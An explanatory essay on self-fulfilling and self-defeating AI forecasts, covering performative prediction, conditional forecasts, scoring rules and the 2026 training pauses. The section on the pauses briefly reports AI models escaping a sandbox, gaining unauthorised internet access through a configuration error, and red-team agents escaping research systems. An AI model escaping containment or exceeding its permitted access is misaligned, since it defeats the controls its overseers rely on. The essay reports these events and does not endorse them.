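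Suppose the event is that AI outperforms humans by 2035, and that warnings make companies and governments more cautious, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.7 − 0.4*p*. A forecaster who ignores her own influence estimates 70% and publishes it, which lowers the true probability to 42%. If she then publishes 42%, companies and governments relax a little and the probability rises to 53%. Only a forecast of 50% is self-consistent, since publishing it makes the true probability 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

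Now suppose forecasts spur companies to race, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*. Publishing 20% raises the true probability to 32%, and publishing 32% raises it to 39%. Again the only correct forecast is 50%. Two forecasters could therefore both be right to publish 50%, even though one thinks AI would probably arrive if nobody worried about it and the other thinks it probably wouldn't arrive if nobody got excited.

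The race formula has another possible meaning. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes forecasts that pull the true probability towards themselves. If the probability is 50% when nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing one moves it 60% of the way to the published figure, the result is also 0.2 + 0.6*p*. In this version, a forecast of 20% discourages companies and lowers the probability from 50% to 32%. So even a forecaster who knows *f* exactly can't tell whether publishing 20% raised or lowered the probability unless she also knows what it would have been without a forecast.

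In the third case, the government bans advanced AI if the published forecast is 50% or more. The true probability is 70% if the forecast is below 50%, and 10% otherwise. No public forecast is correct, because *f* drops from 70% to 10% without ever equalling *p*.

Real governments rarely react so mechanically. If nobody knows exactly which forecast would trigger the ban, the probability of a ban rises gradually with the forecast. Suppose *f* falls in a straight line from 70% at a forecast of 45% to 10% at a forecast of 55%. A correct forecast now exists, at about 48.6%, but it is no use in practice because missing it slightly changes the true probability a lot. Publishing 47% would make the true probability 58%, and publishing 50% would make it 40%.

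*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics find smooth reactions unrealistic and conclude that the 1954 result rarely applies. Jordan showed in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that a correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets around the jumps by choosing the forecast at random. With the strict ban, the forecaster could publish 49% about two-thirds of the time and 50% otherwise. Her average forecast and the event's frequency would then both be 49.3%. But anyone who saw her publish 49% should put the event's probability at 70%. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can be calibrated in this way and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

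A harder problem is that nobody knows *f*. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people react, including how much they believe her. In Palacio-Vera's model, people can correct their expectations after each mistake, so a forecaster may not need to know how much they believe her. This could help with prices or traffic, which people observe repeatedly, but not with a one-time event such as AI first outperforming humans.

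### Have AI forecasts moved money or policy?

Moore's law is the best-known reflexive forecast in computing. Sarma and colleagues describe how it began as an observation about chips and became a plan for the whole industry. Gordon Moore said that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. The US Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its roadmaps.

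Sarma and colleagues think that forecasts of AGI have similar effects, since optimistic ones attract money and talent and make regulation seem more urgent. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. Investment in AI has grown while forecasts have predicted earlier dates for AGI, but better AI could explain both. Investors can respond to an AI company's rising revenue without relying on forecasts.

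Some company leaders hope to influence policy. Hassabis, for example, has acknowledged that this was an aim of his urgent language. His acknowledgement is evidence of what he wanted governments to do, but it doesn't show how they responded.

Better evidence would come from a forecast that changed when AI hadn't. METR's correction of its curve-fitting error in March 2026 was such a change, though probably too small for investors to notice. If correcting a mistake moved a forecaster's well-known median date by ten years, researchers could see whether investment or legislation changed afterward. For now, the evidence that AI forecasts have affected either one is mostly anecdotal.

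### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, two of the leading AI companies held back some of their own work.

| Company | What it held back | Stated or reported reason | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier training, in August | An unreleased model had escaped its *sandbox*, a closed test environment | Over; OpenAI was training again by September |
| OpenAI | Training its most capable models, from 20 September | A research model had gained limited internet access | Over since 1 October |
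| Anthropic | *Pretraining* its next model, from November | Better security and alignment | Continues until at least January |
| Anthropic | Using a new frontier model to build its successors, for 14 days | Slowing AI's improvement of itself | In force |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI's first pause came after the model's escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the second to a configuration error that a model had exploited. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training.

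Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Anthropic has also suspended the public release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026).

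These decisions show that the pace of AI depends partly on companies' choices. They are weaker evidence that forecasts influence those choices. OpenAI's staff had heard forecasts and warnings for years, but OpenAI stopped training only after its own models escaped. The warnings may still have mattered, because someone who has heard that AI might escape human control is likely to take an escape more seriously.

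Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is the best example of a forecast slowing AI down. Amodei says that current models can't yet create their successors without people but may be able to soon, and the rule is meant to slow that process. By its own account, then, Anthropic was acting on a forecast, but METR had also just reported that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, so the company was responding partly to something that was already happening.

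The effects on dates are small so far. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may be substantial for Anthropic's position, but six weeks at one company hardly matters for forecasts that differ by decades.

A waiting period could matter more, because it applies to every new model. If a generation of models takes four months, waiting 14 days lengthens it by at most 12%, while waiting 90 days could lengthen it by 75%. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

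### Forecasts with an "if"

A *conditional forecast* is a probability that holds only if a stated assumption is true. Forecasters can use conditional forecasts when publishing a prediction might prompt a government ban. If they publish "70% without a ban and 10% with one", both figures can be correct whatever the government does after reading them.

Conditional forecasts are also more useful to the government. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecast of 20% gives little information about whether a particular action would change the probability, and they recommend asking how timelines differ under different policies. An official who knows that a ban would lower the probability from 70% to 10% can weigh that reduction against the ban's drawbacks.

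The AI Futures Project's forecasts of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher are also conditional, since they assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible. If a slowdown prevents such a researcher from arriving in 2027, that won't show the forecasts were wrong. But after 2026 any forecaster who misses can use a pause as an excuse, so forecasters should say in advance how large a slowdown would mean the condition wasn't met.

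Forecasters should also say how likely the condition is. Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Her overall probability is 48% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%), so her median date falls after 2027.

Conditional forecasts can show what people disagree about. In the pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters were closer together on whether AI progress would triple in speed when they assumed more capable AI. But they stayed far apart on four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming that progress sped up threefold or even tenfold didn't close this gap, so the two groups disagree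 about what fast AI progress would do to the world, as well as how likely it is. The survey had 18 participants, so the figures are only suggestive.

A conditional forecast can mislead someone who reads it as an estimate of a policy's effect. In a hypothetical example, fast and slow progress are equally likely, and governments are more likely to ban AI if progress is fast.

| | Chance of a ban | AGI by 2035 with a ban | AGI by 2035 without a ban |
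|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Slow progress | 10% | 5% | 20% |

A ban makes AGI less likely in both rows. But if we combine them, the chance of AGI by 2035 is 45% with a ban and only 33% without one, because nearly nine in ten of the futures with a ban have fast progress. An official who compared these two figures would wrongly conclude that bans speed AI up. She should instead ask what would happen if her government imposed a ban for reasons unrelated to how fast AI was improving.

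### Can developers forecast their own decisions?

Suppose someone asks Amodei how likely Anthropic is to start pretraining its next model in January. An outsider would look for evidence, such as how earlier delays ended. Amodei helps make the decision, so it would be odd for him to say "70%" and wait to see what he does. While he is deciding, he needs reasons for and against starting, and a prediction that he will start isn't one of them.

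But people can predict some of their own choices. A smoker who has broken five promises to quit has good reason to doubt his sixth, even if he means it. A company leader also doesn't control everything that affects a decision. Whether Anthropic starts in January depends on investors, rivals and the progress of its security work, which Amodei can only estimate. He recommends waiting periods of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted one of 14, so his wishes are an imperfect guide to what the company will do.

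Outsiders can treat developers' plans as evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if nobody at the AI companies thought they could build an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it won't happen by then. Some researchers there do expect it, which Kokotajlo and colleagues count as weak evidence that it will. But outsiders could count the same opinion twice if company staff get their dates partly from the AI Futures Project and the project moves its dates because of what staff say. Agreement between them would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

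Forecasts are usually scored by rules that reward honesty. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, explains that these rules can fail to reward honesty when a forecast changes the outcome, because the forecaster also gains by making the outcome more predictable.

In the race example, if a company leader publishes the correct forecast of 50%, her expected squared error is 0.25. If she publishes 100%, the true probability rises to 80% and her expected error falls to 0.2. Publishing 0% also gives 0.2, because the true probability falls to 20%. So a leader who cares only about her score should claim certainty in either direction, even though either forecast gets the probability wrong. In the example where warnings cause caution, the honest 50% gets the best score. A developer's good record of predicting its own launch dates may therefore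 show only that it worked hard to meet them, and is weak evidence of how well it would predict events outside its control.

### Is superhuman AI inevitable?

The claim that superhuman AI is inevitable is a forecast of 100%. The best argument for it is that no single company or country can stop everyone else. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company stopped for good, Chinese companies at their present pace would reach the Americans' level within about a year.

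The claim is also more likely to come true over a longer period. If AI has a 2% chance of outperforming humans in each year that it hasn't yet done so, the chance of it happening within a century is 87%. To avoid this, people would have to keep the yearly chance very low for generations. Even at 0.1% a year, the chance over a century is almost 10%.

The case against inevitability starts from the fact that building such AI takes deliberate effort. Frontier companies have paused training when they wanted to, and governments could require longer pauses. A war or economic collapse could also end the work, and nobody has shown that people will find every idea it needs. The companies' pauses are only modest evidence against inevitability, because they were short and rivals could continue. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans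 a superintelligence could become, but they assume it will be smarter.

Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. Merton describes two countries that believe war is inevitable. Each arms itself against the other, and the preparations help cause the war. AI companies may be in a similar position if each keeps developing AI only because it expects the others to.

Suppose there are ten AI companies, and each would stop if it expected at least seven of the other nine to stop, and otherwise continue. A forecast that all ten will stop comes true if every company believes it, and so does a forecast that all ten will continue. The companies' technical abilities therefore don't determine which outcome is more likely.

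If two of the ten companies would continue whatever the others did, the remaining eight could still stop, since each would see seven others stopping. With three such companies, the remaining seven would each see only six others stopping, and all ten would continue. Even with two, superhuman AI might still arrive, though probably later, so an agreement that includes most companies could delay the outcome without preventing it.

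We think these arguments make superhuman AI likely in the long run, if civilisation lasts and no durable agreement prevents it. They are little help in predicting whether it will come in 2030 or 2130. A company that says it must continue because someone else will build it anyway is making a claim about its rivals. It could show that it means this by saying publicly which rivals would have to stop before it would stop too, and how anyone could verify that they had.
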